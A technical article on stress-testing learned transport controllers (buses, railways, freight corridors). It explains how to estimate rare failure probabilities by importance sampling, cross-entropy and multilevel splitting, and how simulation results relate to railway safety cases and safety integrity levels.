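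The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of a search. *MARL-OT* (2025), a method for testing self-driving cars, detected up to 136.2 percent more safety violations than earlier methods, but that figure alone does not show how many different weaknesses the method exposed. A transit tester can group failures by cause and place, then block the known cause and search again. On the example route, with the probability of missing reports set to zero, the search would next find the two long delays. The tester can also start searches from different times of day and penalise paths that resemble earlier ones.

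The standard reward is also the same for all failures, so a 16-minute gap counts as much as a 60-minute one. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the reward to include severity. For a bus route, running separate searches with gap limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes may be simpler.

### Simulator errors and impossible days

A search can exploit any mistake in the simulator that makes failure easier, such as a rule that wrongly forbids overtaking. In the aircraft study, some near collisions followed a sudden manoeuvre towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that their simulator left out the earlier traffic alert that real pilots would have received, so these cases are even rarer than the calculated likelihoods suggest.

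The tester should replay each failure with different simulator settings and, if possible, in a second simulator. If a failure disappears when buses are allowed to overtake, the tester should correct the simulator's overtaking rule and repeat the search.

Because α outweighs almost any improbability, a search that finds no plausible failure will return an implausible one, such as a separate breakdown at every stop, even if the simulator is correct. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the central challenge of such searches as balancing the need to expose failures against the need to keep scenarios valid.

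Sitorus and colleagues address this by restricting what the adversary can do. In earlier studies, the search set a ship's acceleration at short intervals, and the ship could end up chasing its target with abrupt turns. The restricted search instead picks a waypoint and can't pick another until the ship reaches it, and each new waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination. Tight restrictions can hide failures as well as remove absurd ones. An earlier version with one adversary ship found near collisions but no actual ones, so Sitorus and colleagues added more ships.

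Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a power-grid controller with false measurements. They limited most deliberate changes to 10 percent, which earlier work had found the grid's own checks could not detect. Their random faults lasted 30 minutes on average instead of changing at every step. A bus test could similarly allow at most two incidents a day, take their durations from the operator's logs, and cap total demand. The tester can also set a minimum likelihood in advance and discard any failure path below it.

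### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches. They note that in each case, either no failure was reachable from the starting position or the search missed it. With more computing time, the search found failures from more starting positions, so a tester who stopped early would have judged the same software more favourably.

A tester can check the search by planting a known fault. For example, a developer could make the controller hold a bus for two minutes whenever a report goes missing, without telling the person who runs the search. If the search misses this fault, finding no other failures is weak evidence that the controller is sound. If it finds the fault quickly, finding no others is stronger evidence, but only about failures that are no harder to find. The tester should then try a second search method and report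 the number of simulated trips, the disturbances allowed and the closest near miss. If the longest headway was 14 minutes 50 seconds and the limit is 15 minutes, for instance, there is good reason to keep searching.

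## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A failure that occurs once a week and one that occurs once in 25 years call for different decisions, even if they have the same cause. An operator therefore needs to know how often a controller will fail as well as how. Plain random sampling can estimate how often, but it takes more runs than most published tests include.

### What clean runs can establish

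Suppose a tester simulates 50 blockages and sees no failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability, which is close to 3/n for more than about 30 runs. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n approximation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. After 50 clean runs, the upper bound is still about 6 percent. By the exact formula, it is 45 percent after five clean runs and 95 percent after one. Wang and Sun's anomaly tests provide only one run for each event.

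The bound applies only to the kinds of scenarios the tester sampled. Fifty runs of one crash at one stop, with different passengers each time, do not bound the probability of failure after a crash elsewhere. The tester also has to restart the count whenever the developers change the controller.

Measuring a small probability takes far more runs than bounding it. Corso and colleagues give the number as:

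N = (1 − p) / (p × ε²)

Here ε is the relative error, the standard deviation of the estimate divided by p. For a failure probability of one in a billion and an error of 10 percent, N is about 100 billion. A target for absolute error is easier to meet but much less useful. *Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues, 2016) calculates that simulating 26,492 days at a Belgian station, which would take about five days of computing, would give a probability to within one percentage point at 99 percent confidence. That margin is too wide to distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 20,000.

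The 3/n figure is also a pessimistic limit rather than a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and they recommend a Bayesian estimate that includes what is already known about the event. That estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption, or prior. After 50 clean runs, a prior that treats every value of p as equally likely gives an average of 1.9 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral choice, gives 1.0 percent.

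### Adding up the scenarios

Most simulated days contain no disruption, so it is wasteful to simulate whole days and wait for one. The tester can instead estimate how often each scenario occurs and how often the controller fails when it does:

daily failure probability = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + remainder

Each f is the share of days on which a scenario occurs, and each p is the probability of failure on such a day. The remainder covers unlisted events. The table uses illustrative figures for one bus route.

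| Type of day | Share of days | Probability of failure on such a day | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road blockage | 1% | 1.11% | 0.011% |
| Several trips missing in a row | 2% | 5% | 0.100% |
| Vehicle-location outage | 0.5% | 10% | 0.050% |
| None of these | 96.5% | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| Unlisted event | At most 0.3% | Unknown | At most 0.3% |

The listed rows add up to 0.17 percent, or about one day in 585. Missing trips account for more than half of this, so better handling of blockages would hardly change the total. The rows must not overlap, so a day with both a blockage and a location outage needs its own row.

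The last row assumes that the operator found no unlisted event in 1,000 days of records, which limits such events to 0.3 percent of days. Since nobody has tested the controller on them, it might fail every time. The remainder could therefore exceed all the listed rows combined, and more simulation of the listed scenarios would not reduce it. The operator would need about 27,000 days (74 years) without an unlisted event to bring the remainder down to the level of the blockage row.

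*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses a similar decomposition for self-driving cars, combining the occurrence of hazards with the driving policy's failure rate while a hazard is present. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours exceeds 3 percent in the worst case, while at 10⁻⁶ it is well below 1 percent. According to the study, a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ may be very hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n formula, doing so would take 3 million runs without a failure.

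*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding the failure bounds from several scenarios compounds their pessimism. Suppose five scenarios are equally frequent and each has 300 clean runs, which gives each a bound of 1 percent. Weighting these bounds by frequency and adding them also gives 1 percent, but that sum assumes the worst about every scenario at once, although all 1,500 runs were clean. If the frequencies are known, a valid bound on the total is the largest single value of 3f/n, where f is a scenario's frequency and n is its number of clean runs. Here that bound is 0.2 percent, a fifth of the sum.

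### Importance sampling

Even when every run contains a blockage, most blockages are short and harmless. Importance sampling draws severe ones more often than they occur and then corrects for it. Let d(x) be the real probability density of a blockage lasting x minutes, and let I(x) be 1 if the controller fails and 0 if it does not. Then:

p = ∫ I(x) d(x) dx

Multiplying and dividing by a second density, q(x), leaves the value unchanged:

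p = ∫ I(x) × [d(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx

The second integral is an average over durations drawn from q, with each failure weighted by w(x) = d(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The tester may choose any q that can produce every duration that causes a failure.

Suppose a blockage occurs on 1 percent of days and lasts for an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 10 minutes. The controller fails if the blockage lasts more than 45 minutes. Given a blockage, the failure probability is e^(−4.5), or 0.0111. The formula for plain sampling gives about 8,900 runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10 percent.

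Now the tester draws durations with a mean of 45 minutes instead. The weight is:

w(x) = 4.5 × e^(−0.0778x)

About 37 percent of the simulated blockages now cause a failure. A blockage that lasts just over 45 minutes counts as 0.136 of a failure, and one that lasts 90 minutes counts as 0.004. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. The required number of runs is (S/p² − 1)/ε², where S is the average squared weight, counting runs without a failure as zero. Here S is 0.000849.

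| What the tester simulates | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Whole days, with or without a blockage | About 900,000 |
| Blockages only, with a mean of 10 minutes | About 8,900 |
| Blockages only, with a mean of 45 minutes | About 590 |

All three approaches estimate the same daily failure probability of 0.000111, or about one failure in 25 years. Most of the reduction in simulation effort comes from simulating only days with a blockage. This requires no new mathematics, but it requires knowing how often blockages occur.

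The ideal q would draw only durations above 45 minutes, in their real proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and one run would give the exact answer. But writing down that density requires knowing p and which durations cause failure, so practical methods approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

In the example, 45 minutes was an obvious choice because the failure limit was known in advance. In a real test, only the simulator can determine which blockages cause failure. The cross-entropy method finds a suitable q by trial. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as all exponentials, and repeats four steps:

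1. Draw a batch of disturbances from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Rank the runs by how close they came to failure.
3. Select the worst tenth, or all the actual failures if they make up more than a tenth.
4. Refit the distribution to the selected runs, counting each according to its weight.

With a starting mean of 10 minutes, the worst tenth of a large batch are blockages longer than 23 minutes. They average 33 minutes, which becomes the new mean. In the second batch, about a quarter of the blockages exceed 45 minutes, so the tester selects all the actual failures. Refitting gives a mean of 55 minutes, which is about as efficient as a mean of 45 minutes. Two batches are enough because the temporary target in step 3 lets the tester refit the mean before failures become common.

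The method can only find distributions within the chosen family. A single exponential or normal distribution has one centre, so it suits a controller that fails in one way better than one that fails in two unrelated ways.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting keeps the real probabilities and copies the runs that are heading towards failure. The tester sets intermediate levels, such as a blockage that has lasted 15, 30 and 45 minutes. Of 1,000 simulated blockages, about 223 will last 15 minutes. The tester saves the state of the simulation at that point, starts 1,000 new continuations from the saved states, and counts how many reach 30 minutes, then does the same for 45. The failure probability is the product of the three shares:

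0.223 × 0.223 × 0.223 = 0.0111

For a 10 percent error, this takes roughly 1,050 runs at each level, or 3,100 partial runs in total. The advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. If the controller failed only after 90 minutes, plain sampling would need about 810,000 runs, while splitting with six levels would need about 12,500 partial runs. Splitting requires a simulator that can save its state and resume from it with new random draws. If the simulator fixes the full duration of a blockage when the crash happens, every copy of that blockage ends at the same moment and splitting has no benefit.

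Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) avoid this requirement in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* by changing the inputs of whole runs. In each round, they rank the runs by a safety score, discard the safest fraction, replace them with copies of the others, and alter the copies at random while preserving the original probabilities. The score at the cutoff becomes the next level, so levels don't have to be chosen in advance. Using about a hundredth as many simulations as standard methods, they estimated that OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, fails once in 1,250 miles.

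On a railway, the levels can be physical stages leading to an accident. Cappart and colleagues removed a safety condition from a simulated station's interlocking. Their first level was two conflicting routes set at once, the second was two trains on those routes with one track segment between them, and the third was a collision. Splitting took 257 seconds and plain sampling took 1,320. Both methods estimated the probability of a collision during a simulated day at about 94 percent. The experiment illustrates how to choose levels, but it doesn't test splitting on rare events because the collision was almost certain.

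Splitting works best when the score used to choose runs predicts failure well. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of splitting depends strongly on the levels. For a bus route, the longest current headway is an obvious but potentially misleading score, because a 20-minute gap that is shrinking is less dangerous than a 17-minute gap with a crowd at the next stop and no slack left. A better score would include the number of people waiting and how much time the controller can still recover.

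### When disturbances arrive one after another

A bus trip can include a new delay on every link, whereas a blockage has only one duration. If the tester changes the probability of each disturbance, the trip's weight is the product of the individual weights and can vary enormously. Suppose a trip has 135 disturbances, three at each of 45 stops, and each weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average squared weight of the trip is then about 3.8. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it is about 113,000, and a few trips would dominate any estimate.

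Corso and colleagues extended the cross-entropy method to such sequences in 2022. A neural network learns to choose each disturbance based on the current state of the simulation, so it can leave most of a trip unchanged and add disturbances only when they would matter. The simulator's transition probabilities cancel out of the weight, so the tester does not need to know them. When several networks learn together, each specialises in the failures it is most likely to produce.

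They tested two versions of the idea on the pole-balancing controller mentioned earlier, applying random pushes over 20 time steps. The pole, or pendulum, can fall to the left or the right. The table covers the more accurate version, which adjusts the network directly. It gives the average relative error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each, for pushes of fixed sizes and for pushes of any size.

| Method | Fixed sizes | Any size |
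|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Cross-entropy, one distribution | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Sequential method, one network | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Sequential method, two networks | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Sequential method, four networks | 0.11 | 0.14 |

At a failure probability of about 1 in 40,000, plain sampling would typically produce only one or two failures in 50,000 runs. The smallest errors in the table are too close to rank because the reference values are themselves uncertain by 9 or 10 percent. Corso and colleagues estimated those values from 5 million plain runs, which would contain only about 100 to 125 failures.

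The method has not yet worked on problems as complicated as a bus network. In initial experiments, it failed when there were many disturbances to choose at each step. A tester could use it to vary one bus's delays, but probably not the delays of a whole fleet at once.

### Recent methods for slow simulators and reliable controllers

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial truck's driving software in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 plain runs, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided, so the 3/n upper bound on the collision probability is 0.15 percent per run.

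They then trained a diffusion model, a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data. As in the cross-entropy method, each round kept the 30 percent of runs that came closest to a collision and retrained the model on the errors from those runs. Training took 1,000 runs and 13 hours. In 300 further runs with errors from the trained model, the truck collided nine times. Warner and colleagues judge that the truck could have avoided five of these collisions, while the other four would have required harder braking than it was capable of. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 95 percent of its runs, but the errors in those runs were much less likely to occur.

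Both methods favour dangerous errors, so neither percentage is a failure rate. To get a failure probability, a tester would have to weight each collision as in the blockage example. The result would also depend on the assumed errors, which Warner and colleagues set at the limit a sensor specification would allow.

Other recent methods are meant to reduce the number of slow simulations. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, to decide where to sample. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a form of splitting with importance sampling for systems that have several failure regions. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies the idea behind splitting to network failures that develop over time,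 much as a gap between buses grows along a route.

### Confident estimates that are too low

Suppose a bus's deviation from its target time at some stop is normally distributed. The controller fails if the bus is more than three standard deviations late, which opens a gap in front of it, or more than three early, which opens a gap behind. Each kind of failure has a probability of 0.00135, so the total is 0.0027. A tester who considers only late buses centres the sampling distribution at three standard deviations late and runs 10,000 simulations.

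The estimate is 0.00135, with a reported error of about 2 percent. This is half the true value, but nothing in the output shows the mistake. The chance that any given run includes a bus early enough to fail is about one in a billion. If such a run did occur, its weight would be at least 729,000, and the estimated failure probability would jump to 73 or more, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the danger of centring the sampling on one of two separate failure regions.

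The pendulum results contain a similar error. With pushes of any size, a single network tended to find only one direction of fall, and its estimates were consistently about half the true value. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, on a problem with two failure regions, a simple version of the cross-entropy method gave estimates about 50 percent too low, although its own error estimate was usually below 5 percent. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low on the same problem.

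Surrogates can fail in the same way. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) studied structural and mathematical problems in which a surrogate learned from a limited number of exact calculations. In 198 runs the surrogate failed to learn one of the failure regions, and all of them underestimated the failure probability. The stopping rule, which required an estimated error of at most 2 percent, accepted 17 of these runs even though their estimates were between 38 and 89 percent of the true value. The other 181 ran out of calculations before meeting the rule, which at least gave some warning.

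One precaution is to keep drawing some runs from the real distribution. In the example with late and early buses, taking a tenth of the runs from it limits every weight to 10. The 10,000 runs would then include at least one failure from an early bus about three-quarters of the time. Such a failure would reveal the missing region, but the estimate of that region's probability would still be poor. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the weights and derive a high-confidence limit on the failure probability. The precaution does not always work, because a small share of ordinary runs may contain no failures. Corso and colleagues found that it did not improve their pendulum estimates, possibly for this reason.

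A tester can also check importance sampling on a more common event. If plain sampling can measure how often headways exceed 20 minutes, importance sampling should give the same answer before anyone relies on it for 40-minute headways. Failures that an automatic search found earlier provide another check. If the sampling distribution would almost never produce them, it is missing some of the ways the controller can fail.

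### A guaranteed upper bound

Arief and colleagues address this problem by estimating an upper bound instead of the probability itself. This may delay a good controller by overestimating its probability of failure, but an undetected underestimate may put a bad one into service. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, adds that sampling failures more often does not by itself improve an estimate, because the weights can increase its variance.

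The bound assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a combination of disturbances causes a failure, any combination at least as severe in every respect does too. Each clean run then rules out failure in all milder cases. If the controller handles a 30-minute blockage and 50 extra passengers, it must also handle 20 minutes and 40 passengers. The method treats every case that no clean run has ruled out as if it were a failure, and estimates the total probability of those cases. In the blockage example, a clean run at 40 minutes would give a bound of e^(−4), or 1.8 percent, compared with the true probability of 1.1 percent.

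With many disturbances, this region has a jagged edge, and importance sampling needs a separate centre for each important corner. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to draw a smoother boundary that still encloses the whole region. In a simulation of a car following another for 60 seconds, this reduced the number of centres from 5,644 to 42. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million, whereas plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

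The guarantee depends on the assumption, which a transit controller can easily violate. Suppose the software switches to the even-headway rule after location data have been missing for five minutes. A four-minute outage could then do more damage than a ten-minute one, and a tester who saw no failure at ten minutes would wrongly rule out failure at four. Randomness is another obstacle because a controller may survive a 40-minute blockage with one set of passengers and fail with another. The tester therefore has to treat passenger arrivals as disturbances too.

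### How often do the scenarios occur?

A simulation can estimate how often the controller fails in a blockage, but the frequency of blockages has to come from records. Any error in it passes straight into the answer, because the two numbers are multiplied:

| Assumed share of days with a blockage | Daily probability of failure from a blockage | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0000111 | 247 years |
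| 1% | 0.000111 | 25 years |
| 10% | 0.00111 | 2.5 years |

Records are usually too short to estimate the frequency of rare events precisely. If an operator logged seven blockages in two years, the best estimate is about 1 percent of days, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 2 percent. The relative error from counting only seven events is 38 percent. Combining this with a 10 percent simulation error gives an overall error of 39 percent. Running 100 times as many simulations would cut the simulation error to 1 percent, but the overall error only to 38 percent.

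Frequent events are easier to count, though the logs may be incomplete. Nazemi, Labbe and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks*, used staff logs from two Montréal metro lines in 2018, with 171 to 226 disruptions per line and direction. They note that staff did not record disruptions systematically and sometimes entered the wrong times. They corrected the end time of each disruption using the departure of the first train afterwards. *Causal resilience curves* (2023) combined official logs with disruptions detected from abnormal gaps between trains, which yielded 106 disruptions of more than five minutes on four urban lines.

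Errors in the average duration of disruptions can matter more than errors in their frequency. The average disruption lasted 9.5 minutes in one direction of Montréal's Orange Line and 11 minutes in one direction of the Green Line. If durations are exponential, the probability of exceeding 45 minutes is 0.9 percent with the first average and 1.7 percent with the second, so a 16 percent increase in the average nearly doubles the probability.

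The estimate also depends on the shape of the duration distribution. Mo and colleagues note that rail incidents can last from five minutes to several hours. A lognormal distribution with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 20 gives a 3.4 percent chance of exceeding 45 minutes, three times the exponential figure. The chance of exceeding two hours is nearly 800 times the exponential figure. Importance sampling with exponential durations would also become unreliable, because the weights would grow without limit for very long blockages. The tester would need a sampling distribution with an equally heavy tail, or a maximum duration such as the length of the service day.

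The tester should therefore report the frequency, the duration distribution and the conditional failure probability separately, each with its own range. Another operator can then substitute the blockage frequency for its own route without repeating the simulations. Readers can also see whether a limit, such as a railway's tolerable hazard rate, falls inside or outside the range of estimated failure rates.

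## Reading the results for safety-critical transport

Most tests of learned controllers report an average wait or travel time. That average can improve while the worst outcomes get much worse. Even a good measure of the worst delays is weak evidence that people are safe.

### Scoring the same runs in different ways

Suppose a tester runs the even-headway rule and a learned controller through the same 100 disruptions on a bus route. The illustrative results below give the average wait, the longest gap and the recovery time after the disruption ends, all in minutes.

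| Disruption | Runs | Even-headway rule | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short blockage | 80 | 7 / 18 / 20 | 6 / 15 / 15 |
| Long blockage | 16 | 9 / 25 / 35 | 8 / 22 / 30 |
| Blockage with lost location data | 4 | 12 / 35 / 60 | 25 / 70 / over 90 |

On an ordinary day, the average wait is 6.0 minutes under the rule and 5.2 under the learned controller. The usual measures then give:

| Measure | Calculation | Rule | Learned |
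|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | Average over all runs | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Loss against the baseline | Learned minus rule, averaged over the same runs | – | −0.4 |
| Relative degradation | (Disrupted mean − normal mean) / normal mean | 25% | 36% |
| 95th percentile | The 95th of the 100 waits, in ascending order | 9 | 8 |
| Worst-5% average | Mean of the five longest waits | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| Maximum gap | Longest headway in any run | 35 | 70 |
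| Mean recovery time | Runs that never recover count as 90 minutes | 24 | 20 |

The learned controller has the shorter mean wait and wins 96 of the 100 runs. Its 95th percentile is also better, because all four bad runs lie beyond it. The worst-5% average (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) includes those runs and is nearly twice the rule's. Mean recovery time understates the problem because the simulation stopped after 90 minutes. Leaving out the four unrecovered runs would make the learned controller look even better, so a tester should report how many runs never recovered.

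Relative degradation makes the learned controller look worse partly because it does better on ordinary days. On the signal grid, the same measure would make fixed timing look better because it is already slow on ordinary days.

Tail measures need many runs. If 4 percent of disruptions go badly, a test with 20 runs has a 44 percent chance of including none of them. *Graph Learning-Assisted Logic-Based Benders Decomposition for Distributionally Robust In-Station Train Rescheduling* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for rescheduling trains at a five-track station during closures of unknown length. Over 28 test cases, the method averaged 61 minutes of total delay, 16.6 percent less than tabu search, a standard search technique. The comparison with a baseline is useful, but the worst 5 percent of 28 cases is barely more than one case, which is too few to measure the tail.

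### Definitions and results from AI4REALNET

The EU-funded project AI4REALNET develops and evaluates AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. As part of the project, Tjhay and colleagues measure robustness by how stable a controller's behaviour is under disturbance and how much reward it loses. They measure resilience by how well it recovers after its performance drops. Separating the two is useful because the size of the initial loss does not determine whether a controller recovers, or how quickly.

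The power grid tests disturb only the controller's inputs and leave the actual state of the grid unchanged. The equivalent on a bus route would be sending the controller false bus positions while the buses ran as usual. A good score would show only that the controller tolerates bad data.

The project's full protocol is broader. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a report on the EU's research portal, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. These cover recovery after simulated failures and cyberattacks, and operators' workload and trust. The project considers three levels of automation: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. Under AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the results come from two validation campaigns. The CORDIS report covers work up to September 2025 and gives no railway scores.

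The closest railway results come from a dispatching study by Castagna and colleagues, which the project funded. In their hardest test, with 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and at most 5 percent ended in deadlock. Many of the others never departed, because the dispatching policy delayed them until too little time was left. The policy therefore looks much better by its deadlock rate than by its arrival rate, since trains that never depart cannot deadlock.

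The chance of a malfunction falls from 1 in 540 with 7 trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. If this is the chance per train and time step, the whole network has a malfunction about every 77 steps in the easiest test and every 90 steps in the others. The results therefore show only how the dispatcher copes with denser traffic at a nearly constant malfunction rate. Every test includes malfunctions, so there is no undisrupted baseline for calculating relative degradation.

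### How a robustness score can exceed 1

*Simulating Cognitive Smart Freight Corridors with Agent-Based Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez-Ferguson, Camur and colleagues, 2026) simulates electric trucks on a motorway corridor with five charging stations. It compares manual driving, connected trucks that follow fixed rules, and a system with learned control. The learned controllers trained without disruptions. The paper reports a robustness of 1.31 when freight demand doubles, where a score of 1 means that performance matches the undisrupted level.

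| Disruption | Manual trucks | Connected trucks, fixed rules | Learned control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Bad weather | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Charging station failure | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Demand doubles | 0.52 | 0.70 | 1.31 |

The study defines the score only as the ratio of disrupted to undisrupted performance. Allowing for rounding, all 12 published values fit a more specific formula:

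score = (trips completed with the disruption / trips completed without it) × (1 − relative increase in travel time), with a minimum of 0

When demand doubles, the learned system completes 1.32 times as many trips with no increase in travel time, for a score of about 1.31. The score exceeds 1 because more trucks set out. Demand doubles after 30 percent of the run, so if this happens at every terminal, total demand is 1.7 times normal and the corridor serves a smaller share of it. The learned system still copes much better than manual driving, which completes 8 percent fewer trips and takes 43 percent longer.

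The formula also gives a misleading score of zero to the connected trucks with fixed rules. After an accident, they still complete 84 percent of their usual trips, but their travel time rises by 155 percent. Any rise in travel time above 100 percent gives a score of zero, regardless of how many trucks arrive.

Each score compares a system only with itself, so the scores can rank systems in the wrong order. When a charging station fails, the fixed-rule system scores 1.02 and the learned system 0.99, but applying the published changes to their normal throughput gives about 84 trips an hour for the fixed-rule system and 97 for the learned one. The score also doesn't count stranded trucks. In separate tests at different levels of demand, 0.1 to 6.4 percent of trucks were stranded under learned control.

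Learning may not account for all of the advantage. In the learned system, 70 percent of the trucks are autonomous, and the controller can open a priority lane along the whole corridor. Comparing it with a simple rule that has the same trucks and priority lane would show how much the learning contributes. Martinez-Ferguson and colleagues also ran each condition only five times and describe the results as preliminary.

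### Three claims and the evidence for each

Readers can easily take a good robustness score as support for a stronger claim than the test allows.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The controller beats a baseline in these scenarios | Both controllers face the same events with the same equipment and information, over enough runs and separately trained copies |
| It fails no more often than a stated rate | A failure definition fixed in advance, runs drawn from a stated distribution of events, and records of how often those events occur |
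| It is safe to operate | A safety case that covers the whole system, including its hazards, protection, people and procedures |

The T-REX signal tests support only comparisons between controllers. Runs without failures can put an upper bound on a failure rate, but only for events like those sampled. Neither result establishes safety, because a controller can beat its baseline and still fail too often, and a low rate of long waits is not evidence about collisions.

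CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), a draft new edition of the European standard for railway signalling electronics, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A safety case is the documented demonstration that a product meets its specified safety requirements. According to CENELEC's *EN 50126-2* (2017), which covers railway systems more generally, it includes a system definition, quality and safety management reports, and a technical safety report. If the project requires an independent assessment, assessors examine the case before the system is accepted. Simulation results can be part of this evidence but cannot replace it. According to iESM's *AN9 Issue 1.2*, a guidance note on safety engineering, even careful protection against design errors does not make a system safe if its safety requirements are wrong.

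### Tolerable hazard rates

A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as an interlocking that lets two trains onto conflicting routes. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest frequency at which the railway will accept that condition. *Systematic allocation of safety integrity requirements* describes how the railway authority lists the hazards and their tolerable rates, and the supplier works out what each subsystem must achieve. EN 50126-2 provides methods for this but sets no targets for particular applications, such as a learned dispatcher.

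Engineers then give each electronic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). The second column below lists the rates from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a study from the train manufacturer Alstom. The last column applies the 3/n bound to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Tolerable rate per hour and function | Average time between failures | Failure-free operation needed to show the upper limit |
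|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 34,000 years |

The draft EN 50129 is consistent with the top of this scale, since it uses the term "basic integrity" for safety-related functions with a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour or higher. The limit is a tolerable functional failure rate, which applies to one function, but several functions may contribute to the same hazard. On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking and speed control are SIL 4 and the door controls are SIL 3.

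To show such rates in simulation, a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 processors would get through 34,000 years in less than two weeks, and importance sampling could shorten that. It would be harder to make the simulator include every event that could cause the hazard more than once in 100 million hours. An operator with 20 years of continuous records has about 175,000 hours of data. If a type of event never occurred in that time, the records only give an upper limit on its rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the controller might fail whenever such an event happened, the records could not support even SIL 1.

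The rates are also only part of what a level requires. Engineers can estimate how often random faults, such as a worn-out component, occur. Software errors, however, are systematic and recur whenever the same conditions do. Rail standards therefore also require particular methods of design, checking and testing, some of which do not suit neural networks. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues give the example of code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. A single input can run every line of a neural network's code and reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves on other inputs. They conclude that current standards don't fully address AI and that railways don't use it for safety-critical functions. The research project safe.trAIn (2025) likewise found no railway safety standard for AI that detects obstacles.

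The SIL rates measure dangerous failures, so they can't be compared directly with service failure rates or model accuracy. In the earlier importance-sampling example, long blockages caused a service failure on 0.0111 percent of days, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. That number falls within the SIL 1 range, but it does not qualify the controller for a SIL because the failure was not a hazard. Accuracy is not a failure rate either. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues contrast the SIL rates with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy typical of AI models. A model with 99 percent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour if it decides once a second, but only one every 100 days if it decides once a day. To get a hazard rate, an engineer also has to know how many of those errors are dangerous.

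### What a safety argument needs beyond simulation

Independent protection can make a learned controller's error rate much less important. If an interlocking develops a dangerous fault once in a billion hours, and engineers find it within an hour, the interlocking is faulty for about a billionth of the time. Even if a learned dispatcher requested conflicting routes every hour, the interlocking would let one through only about once in a billion hours.

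This calculation assumes that the two fail independently. If a faulty track sensor reports an occupied section as clear, the dispatcher may send a train there while the interlocking cannot detect the danger. EN 50126-2 therefore requires an analysis of common causes of failure. The safety case must also cover hazards outside the interlocking's control. For example, a dispatcher could leave a full train in a hot tunnel for an hour without setting conflicting routes, and passengers may become ill or try to walk out along the track.

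A designer can also restrict what the learned part does. In the station study by Li and colleagues, a neural network only decides the order in which an optimiser works on parts of the problem. Whatever order the network chooses, the optimiser enforces the rule that two trains cannot occupy the same section of track at once. A poor choice may waste computing time or produce a worse timetable.

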